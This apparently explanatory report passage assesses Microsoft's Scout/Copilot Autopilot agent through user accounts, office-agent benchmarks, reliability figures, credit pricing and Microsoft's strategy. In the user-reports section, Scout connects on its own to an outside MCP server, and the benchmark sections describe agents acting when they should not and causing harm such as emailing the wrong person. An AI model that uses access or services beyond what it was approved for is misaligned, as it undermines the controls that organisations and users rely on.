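The sceptical view is that these agents differ little from chat assistants. Scout's heartbeat was only a repeated prompt, and users reach Google's Tasks by flipping a switch in a chat window, though Google calls it "a true AI agent rather than just a conversational tool".

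For the June preview, the sceptics are mostly right about the timer but less right about the permissions, because Scout was allowed to do less in the background than in a conversation. Its extra reach came from running on the user's computer, with or without a timer.

Autopilot is harder to reproduce with a timer. Someone has to turn "get the brochure out by Friday" into a reminder for Tom on Tuesday and a question for Dana on Wednesday night, and in June the user did that. But an engineer could reproduce part of Autopilot by giving a chat assistant the goal and its earlier notes every morning and asking what to do next, so the change in the software may be gradual.

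The change is more abrupt for Dana's colleagues. Tom can mention her Autopilot in a Teams thread and ask it to book a call, whereas he can't open her conversation with Copilot Chat and ask it for the new deadline. Her employer also has another account to manage.

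## How well Scout works

Microsoft has published no success rate, error rate or estimate of time saved for Scout. Microsoft's FAQ lists what the company evaluates but gives no scores, and Copilot Autopilot doesn't seem to have public figures either.

The remaining evidence varies widely in strength. Employee downloads of the internal version mainly show curiosity. A staged demonstration shows that Scout can complete a task at least once, on an example Microsoft chose. Accounts by people who used the preview for weeks are more useful because they also report Scout's shortcomings. The only careful measurements come from tests of other agents, some of which use the same models as Scout and do similar work.

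### What users report

Oliver Shackley, a Microsoft employee, wrote Context Window's *Sixty days with Microsoft Scout* (2026) after using Scout for two months. He keeps Teams on "do not disturb" almost all the time, and Scout's heartbeat checks his messages every 30 minutes for anything urgent, such as a note from his manager. Every Friday, an automation gathers product news from internal sources and specific senders and turns it into a dashboard. He also has Scout quiz him when he studies.

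His complaints are fairly mild. Scout's visible browser interrupts him, though he can set it to run invisibly. His impression is that Scout gets him "60 percent of the way" to a finished presentation, while the Copilot inside PowerPoint gets him closer to 90. He finds the quality depends heavily on how well he has set up memories and skills, and he still spot-checks the results. He doesn't report how many urgent messages the heartbeat missed, which matters a great deal to someone who has silenced Teams.

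Scout built Sutheesh an interactive dashboard of made-up cloud costs from a one-line prompt in under a minute. He estimates that building it by hand would have taken an hour. He also warns that new releases came roughly weekly and that users couldn't go back to an earlier one. An automation that worked on Friday could therefore break on Monday, with no quick way to restore it.

Copilot at Work's *Microsoft Scout is not just another AI assistant* describes three people's first days with the preview. Danny used to export sales records by hand and analyse them in a separate program. Scout opened the records in a browser, found the entries that broke the rules, saved a summary to SharePoint and listed the entries in a Teams message. Hakim wanted a weekly digest of AI news, and Scout assembled the first edition within ten minutes. When it couldn't read one site directly, it found the site's MCP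 server, connected to it and registered it as a regular source. Hakim was pleased, but a company that wants to approve outside MCP servers first would consider this a failure.

These accounts are good evidence that Scout can do real office work, but poor evidence of its reliability. None of the users counted how often Scout went wrong, and someone who gave up on it after a week is unlikely to have written a guide to it. Sutheesh probably works at Microsoft too, since he used the app under its internal name.

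### Tests that give the agent a task

Four tests from 2026 give an agent an office task and check the result: *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller), *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues), *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues) and *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues).

| Test | Tasks | Best result | How it differs from Scout's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench, June | 690 tasks with email, calendars, customer records and project boards | 97.7% (Claude Fable 5) | Small, tidy inbox and calendar; the answers have been public since 2024 |
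| ClawsBench, April | 20 ordinary tasks and 24 safety tasks in copies of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar and document services | 63% on OpenClaw | Google's services and Slack; older models |
| EmailBench, September | 206 tasks with email, calendars, contacts and to-do lists | 33.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Only 65 emails; mostly older models; some tasks lacked the tools they needed |
| OfficePrism, November | 420 requests in Chinese, each within one business function, such as finance | 76.4% (Kimi K3) | No work across departments; mostly Chinese models |

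Differences between models can't explain the whole spread in benchmark scores. GPT-5.5 scored 94.9% on WorkBench and 27.7% on EmailBench. TestingCatalog's *Early look Microsoft rolls out Scout AI agent to Frontier users* found that model in the June preview's model menu. Both tests involve email and calendars, but they differ in their tasks, tools and grading, so a model's score on either one does not give Scout's success rate.

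WorkBench probably makes agents look better than they are. Styles and Miller point out that a real inbox holds thousands of old messages and spam, and that newer models may have seen the answers in training. Still, the improvement since 2024, when GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks, is too large to dismiss. Harmful mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9% for the best model. The remaining errors can be ordinary. In one task, a user asks the model to book a meeting with Dmitri if he has overdue work. Dmitri has two tasks due that day and none overdue, but the model books the meeting anyway.

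The choice of model matters even between neighbouring versions. GPT-5.4, which Copilot at Work lists among Scout's options, completed 78.6% of WorkBench tasks and caused harm in 16.8%, while GPT-5.5 caused harm in 3.9%. A Scout user who picked GPT-5.4 could have had a much worse assistant without knowing why.

EmailBench probably understates the agent's ability. When the agent moved messages, its view of the mailbox didn't update, so it couldn't properly check its own work. Missing tools are a less convincing explanation for the low scores, because the best score fell to 28.3% when Singh and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, excluded 54 tasks with known access problems.

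The best model tested passed only a third of the tasks, although 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error. In one run, the agent made 29 calls to sort an inbox, created the same three folders twice, and reached its step limit before finishing. A Scout user who sees a log full of successful actions should still check whether the job is done.

Tasks that combine several kinds of data are harder. On EmailBench, the best model passed 37.7% of tasks involving one kind, such as messages, but 16.7% of those involving three. In OfficePrism, the median score fell from 83.8% for a single direct request to 56.6% for the most complex tasks. This is discouraging for Scout, since much of its appeal is its ability to work across email, calendars and files.

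The software around the model also affects the result. Liu and colleagues ran the same ten models in five agent programs, and a model's best and worst scores typically differed by 8.6 percentage points. OpenClaw had the lowest median of the five, at 61.5% or 63.9% depending on how the agent found its tools. OpenClaw's scores may have little relevance to the June preview, which probably ran on GitHub Copilot's agent loop.

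For finished documents, *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) reports that agents make meaningful progress but remain substantially behind people in quality. This fits Shackley's experience with presentations.

### Tests that make the agent find the work

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to Scout's job. The researchers work at Microsoft and ran their agent on the GitHub Copilot SDK, which Scout's desktop app is also built on. The agent receives one simulated employee's email, chats, calendar, files and business records as they stood on a certain date. Without being given a task, it has to work out what that employee owes other people.

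The agent first reads recent records to learn the employee's role and projects. It then looks for requests and promises, leaving out any that somebody has already answered or that belong to a colleague, and carries out each task in a fresh session. Software scores the tasks by comparing the workspace before and after, so an email counts only if it reached the right people, and a task the agent never found scores zero.

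Chen and colleagues tested 17 models on 120 tasks belonging to 44 employees. Average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1. Document tasks can earn partial credit, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the agent fully completed 70% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weakest models, overlooked half of the tasks. Mid-ranked models found most of them but often stopped before doing the work. The strongest models failed mainly while carrying out tasks, most often in business systems such as those for sales and finance.

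Users of a weak model need to look for requests it missed, while users of a strong one should spend more time checking the finished work.

AutoBuddy had advance permission to make any change, whereas heartbeat in the June preview skipped actions that needed approval. In that respect the test is closer to Copilot Autopilot, at least where an administrator has turned on automatic approval. Some mistakes also had fewer consequences than they would in a real office, because the agent carried out only tasks that matched a real one. If it mistook a colleague's job for the employee's, its precision score fell, but it did not then do that job and cause confusion.

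Agents commonly do too much. *ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) had agents keep a user's timetable up to date by following chat conversations. The agents frequently acted when they shouldn't have, and struggled when someone cancelled an event. In an office, an agent could turn down a real meeting because a cancelled one was still in the calendar.

Autopilot's goals can last for weeks, and few tests cover work of that length. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) sets 200 such tasks from everyday life, including travel plans that change without notice to the agent. The strongest model averaged only 32.5 over three tries. Keeping a procurement process on track also depends on noticing unannounced changes, although these tasks aren't office work.

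### Why consistency matters more in the background

When an agent works unattended, how often it succeeds on every one of several attempts at a task is more informative than its success rate on a single attempt. A person who gets a bad answer from a chat assistant can ask again, but nobody sees an unattended agent's bad answer in time to do that.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how different those two rates can be. Their 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. The questions were developed from ones that some model had already got wrong, and 73% of the errors involved images, so neither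 rate is a good estimate of how well a model reads email. Still, someone who saw only the single-try rate would expect a much steadier assistant than someone who saw the stricter rate.

Small error rates also add up over a day of 36 heartbeat checks. If each check is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 36 are right is about 70%.

| Each check is right | Chance of an error-free day | Chance of an error-free five-day week | Average errors per week |
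|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 70% | 16% | 1.8 |
| 99.9% of the time | 96% | 84% | 0.18 |

Even a 99% success rate can mislead, because most checks are easy. If an agent makes 36 checks in a day and three urgent emails arrive, it will be right on at least 33 checks, or 92%, even if it never reports anything. A company testing Autopilot should count missed emails and mistaken actions instead of the percentage of checks that went well.

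Real errors probably aren't independent, since a model tends to fail on the same things each time. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on the same 50 computer tasks. The model fully completed 42 tasks in every run and never fully completed six, so the result varied on only two.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found a similar pattern in 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or handling a refund. Each model tried every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single tries and got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. If every try had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would get a task right all 20 times only about three times in 10,000, so the model evidently handled some tasks dependably and others badly. Kimi K3 succeeded on 57.4% of single tries, not far behind, but got only 17.6% of the tasks right every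 time, which would make it a much worse choice for unattended work.

When errors cluster in this way, more days have none. In the extreme case, where all 36 checks in a day are right or wrong together, 99 days in 100 are perfect and the average number of errors stays the same. But repeating a check no longer helps. According to Shackley, each heartbeat run carries nothing over from the last. If errors were independent, the 11:00 check would almost certainly catch an urgent email that the 10:30 check had missed. But if the model misjudged the email because of its wording, it will probably misjudge it again at 11:00 and for the rest of the day.

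### Time saved and money returned

Scout saves time only if doing a task by hand would take longer than setting up the agent and checking its work. Hakim's news digest had been on his to-do list for weeks before Scout dealt with it in half an hour, but Copilot at Work doesn't estimate how long it would have taken by hand. Shackley thinks his effort on skills and preferences was worthwhile, but he doesn't say how many hours it took.

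Companies may find the benefit harder to see than individuals do. In TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026), Bob O'Donnell writes that there are many stories of individuals doing impressive work with agents, but also recent ones of companies that haven't seen the return they expected. He doesn't name the companies or give figures, so the evidence is weak, but the claim is plausible. The people who write about Scout enjoy tuning it, while a company that gives an agent to 5,000 employees will have many who never write a skill. The hour that Danny saves on sales records also earns the company nothing unless he uses it well.

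A customer could measure this by giving Autopilot to a randomly chosen half of a department for a few months, then comparing how long each half takes to do the same kinds of work. The totals should include time spent checking drafts and fixing mistakes, including time spent by colleagues who don't have the agent. Results for Copilot Chat can't replace such a trial, because people prompt Chat and read its answers straight away.

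## Release, price and place in Microsoft's strategy

Microsoft changed Scout's pricing when it renamed the agent Copilot Autopilot. The June preview used a subscription meant for programmers. Copilot Autopilot requires a Copilot licence, and Microsoft charges extra for the work the agent does.

### From Scout to Autopilot

Microsoft renamed Scout "Autopilot" less than four months after launching it. Spataro announced the change on 25 September in a post called *Introducing the new Copilot with Home, Code and Autopilot*. Constantin reported that the redesigned Copilot app has three sections: Home, which combines Chat and Cowork; Code, which lets people build small apps and dashboards by describing them; and Autopilot, the agent "previously called Scout". Word, Excel and PowerPoint also run inside the app.

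| Date in 2026 | What Microsoft did | Who could use the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Released Scout as an experimental desktop app | Frontier customers in the United States |
| 25 September | Renamed it and announced its place in the new Copilot app | No new customers yet |
| End of September | Planned a private preview of the cloud version | A restricted group of testers |
| 17 November | Began the wider rollout | Frontier customers |

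Among reporters writing in June, Heath expected the OpenClaw-powered version later that summer, while Warren expected a limited preview of the cloud version in the following months and a broader release afterwards. Warren was closer, because even the private preview wasn't due until after the summer, and Frontier customers waited until five and a half months after Build. Nadella had told the Build audience that Scout would come by default in the Copilot app. Autopilot now has a section there, but most customers can't use it.

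In September, Microsoft had no date for general availability. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* that Autopilot would go through a more restricted test than the rest of the app, and that a broad release would depend on how testers rated it. Constantin quotes Jacob Andreou, the executive vice president for Copilot, as saying that the autonomy and flexibility of a long-running agent make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin", which is a good reason for going slowly.

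It is unclear whether Microsoft still offers the June desktop app. Millward calls Autopilot "a renamed and revamped version of Scout", which suggests that Microsoft doesn't plan to sell both, but he gives no end date for the desktop app. Companies that still run it have reason to ask Microsoft how long it will receive security fixes, since it can read email and run commands.

The new name is also awkward because Microsoft already had an unrelated Autopilot in Intune, which sets up new computers. Asböck (2026), in *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model*, warns readers not to confuse the two. Administrators are the most likely to mix them up, since they had to use Intune to switch on Scout in June.

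### What the June preview cost

Scout's first users paid for its language model through GitHub Copilot, which changed its pricing the day before Scout's launch. According to Foley (2026), in *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*, every plan would include a monthly allotment of credits from 1 June. Each request would use credits based on its token count and the model's listed rate.

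DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) reports that for the first three months, GitHub included $30 of usage a month with a Business seat and $70 with an Enterprise seat. In September these amounts fell to $19 and $39, while the subscription price stayed the same.

Heartbeat could use up the smaller allowance quickly. If each check sends the model 10,000 tokens at $5 per million, it costs 5 cents. Checking every 15 minutes for nine hours a day would take 756 checks in a month of 21 working days and cost about $38, twice the Business allowance. Checking every two hours would cost about $5 a month. The 5-cent figure is an assumption, but the 15-minute setting costs about eight times as much as the two-hour one whatever the price of a check.

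### What Autopilot costs

An employee needs a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence to use Autopilot, and the employer must also pay for Copilot Credits. The licence costs $30 per user per month and covers everyday work in Copilot, such as summarising a document. Autopilot, Cowork and Code use credits, which cost 1 cent each. In September Asböck expected these options to appear in Copilot for everybody, including employees who couldn't use them because their organisation hadn't enabled credits.

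Companies can also buy credits a year in advance. Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance* lists discounts from 5% on 300,000 credits to 20% on 300 million. Unused credits expire at the end of the year, so a company that pays $2,850 for 300,000 credits loses money on the deal if it uses fewer than 285,000. This is a real risk because nobody has used Scout for a full year.

Microsoft says the number of credits a Cowork task uses depends on the models, the time the agent runs, the context it draws from the organisation's data, and the actions it takes. The guidance has no section on Autopilot, so Cowork's rates are the best available guide to Autopilot's.

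Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*, reports Microsoft's estimates of how many credits a task uses. A light task, such as writing a weekly status update from a handful of sources, uses up to 300. A medium task, such as preparing a briefing document, a spreadsheet and a presentation for a meeting, uses up to 700. A heavy task, such as analysing months of product data, uses more than 700.

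Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026) reports that Microsoft revised these estimates in July, a month after publishing them. It raised the minimum for a light task from 70 to 100 credits and lowered the threshold for a heavy task from 1,500 to 700. The higher minimum suggests that light tasks use more credits than Microsoft had expected, while the lower threshold only reclassifies some tasks as heavy.

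### A month of Autopilot for one employee

Suppose Dana's Autopilot writes a short briefing every working day, prepares one meeting each week and does one large analysis a month. It also checks for new messages every 30 minutes during a nine-hour day. The table uses Microsoft's Cowork ranges for the first three jobs, with an assumed ceiling of 1,500 credits for the analysis. Microsoft hasn't published a rate for checking messages, so the figure of 10 credits per check is a guess.

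| Work in a month | Credits each | Total credits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 daily briefings | 100–300 | 2,100–6,300 | $21–$63 |
| 4 meeting packs | 300–700 | 1,200–2,800 | $12–$28 |
| 1 large analysis | 700–1,500 | 700–1,500 | $7–$15 |
| 378 message checks | 10 | 3,780 | $38 |
| All of it | | 7,780–14,380 | $78–$144 |

With the licence, Dana's employer would pay between $108 and $174 a month. If an hour of her time costs the company $50, Autopilot has to save her about 2 to 3.5 hours a month to break even, after subtracting the time she spends checking its work. That seems achievable for someone with a lot of routine coordination to do.

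The estimate depends most on the last job. If Microsoft 365 alerts Autopilot to new messages and the alerts cost nothing, the credits come to between $40 and $106. If every check costs as much as the smallest light task, the checks alone cost $378, far more than all the useful work. A company should therefore use its trial to measure what Autopilot spends on a day when it has nothing to report.

Microsoft gave one real cost figure at Ignite. According to *Meter Made* (Shelton, 2026), Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, showed the audience how he had prepared a speech with Copilot. Copilot researched the topic, built the slides and a spreadsheet, and coded a 3D demonstration. Althoff then set up an Autopilot to keep everything current. His usage tracker showed about 10,000 credits, or $100, for two hours of his time.

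Shelton, who advises companies on Microsoft licences, estimates what such jobs would cost an organisation with 6,000 Copilot users. If each user did one a month, the credits would cost $7.2 million a year, compared with $2.16 million for the licences. This estimate is probably too high for ordinary office work, since most employees don't write conference speeches or need 3D demonstrations. In his more cautious case, one user in ten does such a job every week, and the credits cost $3.12 million a year, still more than the licences.

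### Spending limits

Administrators can prevent unexpected charges. Microsoft does not charge for credits until an administrator creates a spending policy. Millward reports that the policy can set budgets for the whole organisation, groups and individual users. Microsoft's overview of usage-based billing also describes alerts and hard caps.

A hard cap is less convenient for an always-on agent than for a chat assistant. Chris Regan, whose company sells and manages Microsoft products, told Millward that some users reach their quota a week into the month and ask for more. If Dana's Autopilot reaches its cap on the 8th, it presumably stops following her procurement process until someone raises the limit or the month ends. Without a clear warning, she might take its silence to mean the suppliers were on schedule.

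One default setting could also undo careful budgeting. Niiranen (2026), in *Protect your wallet*, found 14 services in his own tenant that could use credits under a spending policy. An option to "Allow new Agents and services as they become available" was on by default, and he considers it reckless to leave it on. A company that does so agrees to pay for products Microsoft hasn't announced yet, though a budget on the policy would still limit the spending.

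### Why Microsoft wants agents that keep working

Usage billing gives Microsoft a strong financial reason to sell always-on agents. People prompt a chat assistant only when they think of it, and under a flat licence Microsoft earns nothing extra when they do. An agent that follows a project for weeks keeps using credits while its user is asleep or in meetings. In Shelton's cautious case, the credits would more than double Microsoft's Copilot revenue from that customer.

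There is also a practical argument for charging by usage. Niiranen points out that traditional software is expensive to develop but cheap to distribute, whereas a language model costs money every time someone uses it. With a flat fee, light users would have to subsidise colleagues whose agents run all night, or Microsoft would have to limit everyone's usage.

Microsoft also counts credit purchases toward the Azure spending commitments that many large customers have made. Autopilot may therefore seem almost free to a manager whose company is behind on its commitment.

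Microsoft's second advantage is the data it already holds. Spataro says Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes, or 19.5 billion gigabytes. A rival's agent needs permission and a connection to reach a customer's share of that data, and Microsoft can charge for the connection, so it can earn money from customers who prefer another company's agent. Work IQ costs nothing extra inside Copilot, but when an outside agent uses it through the APIs, Microsoft charges a tenth of a credit for each tool call and a variable amount for questions.

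Herrera writes that Nadella also wants the new Copilot to win subscriptions and to keep newer AI companies from sidelining Microsoft's office software. If employees start their day by telling ChatGPT or Claude what they need, another company's agent will do the work in Word and Outlook. The employer may keep paying for those apps, but it will have less reason to pay Microsoft another $30 for Copilot.

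Microsoft's rivals OpenAI and Google both have always-on agents, and OpenAI has its own combined app. LeMagIT's *Microsoft unifie les capacités de Copilot et scinde son modèle tarifaire* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the French company Mistral had brought their agents together in a single interface before Microsoft did. Nadella described the new Copilot as "a new OS for work", meaning that people would start all their work there, as they once did from the Windows desktop.

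### Depending less on OpenAI

Microsoft invested early in OpenAI and built the first versions of Copilot on its models, but has since started buying from other labs too. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) states that Cowork ran on Anthropic's models at its release in June, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was available only to Frontier customers. Spataro argued in November that "No single lab is the best at everything", and that customers shouldn't have to pick one.

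This makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI but more dependent on Anthropic. Microsoft's licensing guidance lists enabling Anthropic as a requirement for using Cowork. Both suppliers also sell agents that compete with Microsoft's, so part of what a customer pays for credits presumably goes to a rival.

Microsoft's own models could change that. The company calls them MAI models, after Microsoft AI, the division Mustafa Suleyman leads, and it introduced its own reasoning model at Build alongside Scout. Shelton reports that at Ignite, less than an hour after Althoff showed his $100 bill, Suleyman said he hears from finance and technology chiefs that their spending on tokens is rising steeply and that, at the prices of the most advanced models, "the math just isn't sustainable". Suleyman offers cheaper models from Microsoft as the solution.

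In June Microsoft also promised a model called Cowork 1, which would handle everyday tasks at a "substantially lower cost". It fits the same strategy whether Microsoft trained it from scratch or adapted another company's model. Microsoft hasn't said whether Autopilot uses Cowork 1 or any MAI model.

Shelton objects that a cheaper model lowers the price of a token but not the number of tokens an agent uses. He cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that the cost of running models for each agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, even as token prices fall. If token prices halved over that period, each workflow would have to use more than ten times as many tokens for the forecast to come true.

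When an agent sends email, a weaker model's mistake, such as writing to the wrong client, can also outweigh the money saved by using it. In the WorkBench tests, one model caused harm about four times as often as its successor. Customers who let Copilot's Auto feature choose the model rely on Microsoft to balance quality against cost well, including on tasks where Microsoft pays less if it picks the cheaper model.

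### Critics and defenders

The new app was partly a response to complaints about Microsoft's earlier branding. Herrera reports that critics thought the company's sprawling collection of Copilot products confused customers. Putting Chat and Cowork behind one prompt box should help, because employees no longer have to know which product does what.

With Scout, though, Microsoft made the confusion worse by introducing it as the first of a category called Autopilots and then renaming it Autopilot. A new name was defensible because the cloud agent, unlike the desktop app, has its own identity and works toward goals. But a name that Microsoft had never used would have made that difference clearer.

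At Ignite, Microsoft also announced many features that customers couldn't use yet. Office Watch counted 215 across all its products, of which only 76 were generally available that day, most of them for Azure. Companies need advance notice of large changes, but an employee who read about Autopilot in November would probably have looked for it in the Copilot app and found that it didn't work.

Microsoft defends its pricing by saying that ordinary work remains unmetered. Nicole Herskowitz, the corporate vice president for Microsoft 365 and Copilot, said in a statement quoted by Millward that "when every task has a meter, companies may ration access". Microsoft compares its $30 licence with $20 plans for Claude and ChatGPT, and says those plans may charge extra for 15 kinds of everyday task that its own licence covers. Because Microsoft is the seller, customers should check this comparison against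 the tasks their own staff do.

Herskowitz's argument also applies to Autopilot. If metering leads companies to ration AI, they will ration the agent that Microsoft presents as everybody's personal assistant, and senior staff will probably get it first. Rationing may be sensible while the agent is new and makes mistakes, but it would leave some employees without the assistant.

Microsoft has offered some customers free credits, though few per person. According to Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Capacity Packs promotion*, a company that buys five packs of credits and at least 300 new licences for Microsoft 365 E7, an expensive bundle that includes Copilot, gets another five packs free. Together, the free packs contain 125,000 credits a month. Divided among 300 people, that is about 417 credits each a month, enough for one medium task.

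Niiranen complains more about how often the rules change than about the price. Microsoft's credits guide grew from 12 pages to 41 in just over five months, and he can't recall the company ever revising its licensing terms so quickly. Licensing School counted four versions in September and four more in October. Microsoft keeps adding products to the guide, which may explain some of the revisions, but a company that sets its budget once a year still can't plan well around a document that changes every week or so.

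John Snyder, who runs a company that sells Microsoft products, was less worried. He told Millward that usage billing was "unlikely to be a big deal" because the affected customers already pay for Azure by use. Snyder and Regan both earn money helping customers with such changes, but they also hear from customers when a bill is too high.

It is harder to establish whether customers asked for an always-on agent. OpenClaw's popularity shows that many people wanted one, though they chose free software that they controlled. *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI* (Bishop, 2026) describes the September launch as a push to boost adoption, which suggests that demand for Copilot had fallen short of Microsoft's hopes. Most of Regan's customers stay within what their licences include, but some of the heaviest users of agents are people he would "never have expected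 in a million years".

All of this evidence is consistent with a few enthusiasts and many people who rarely use the product. Microsoft plans to rely on testers' ratings to decide when to release Autopilot widely, but the testers are Frontier customers, who signed up for experimental products and are more likely than most to enjoy them. Microsoft would learn more from how many departments keep paying for Autopilot out of their own budgets after the first few months.
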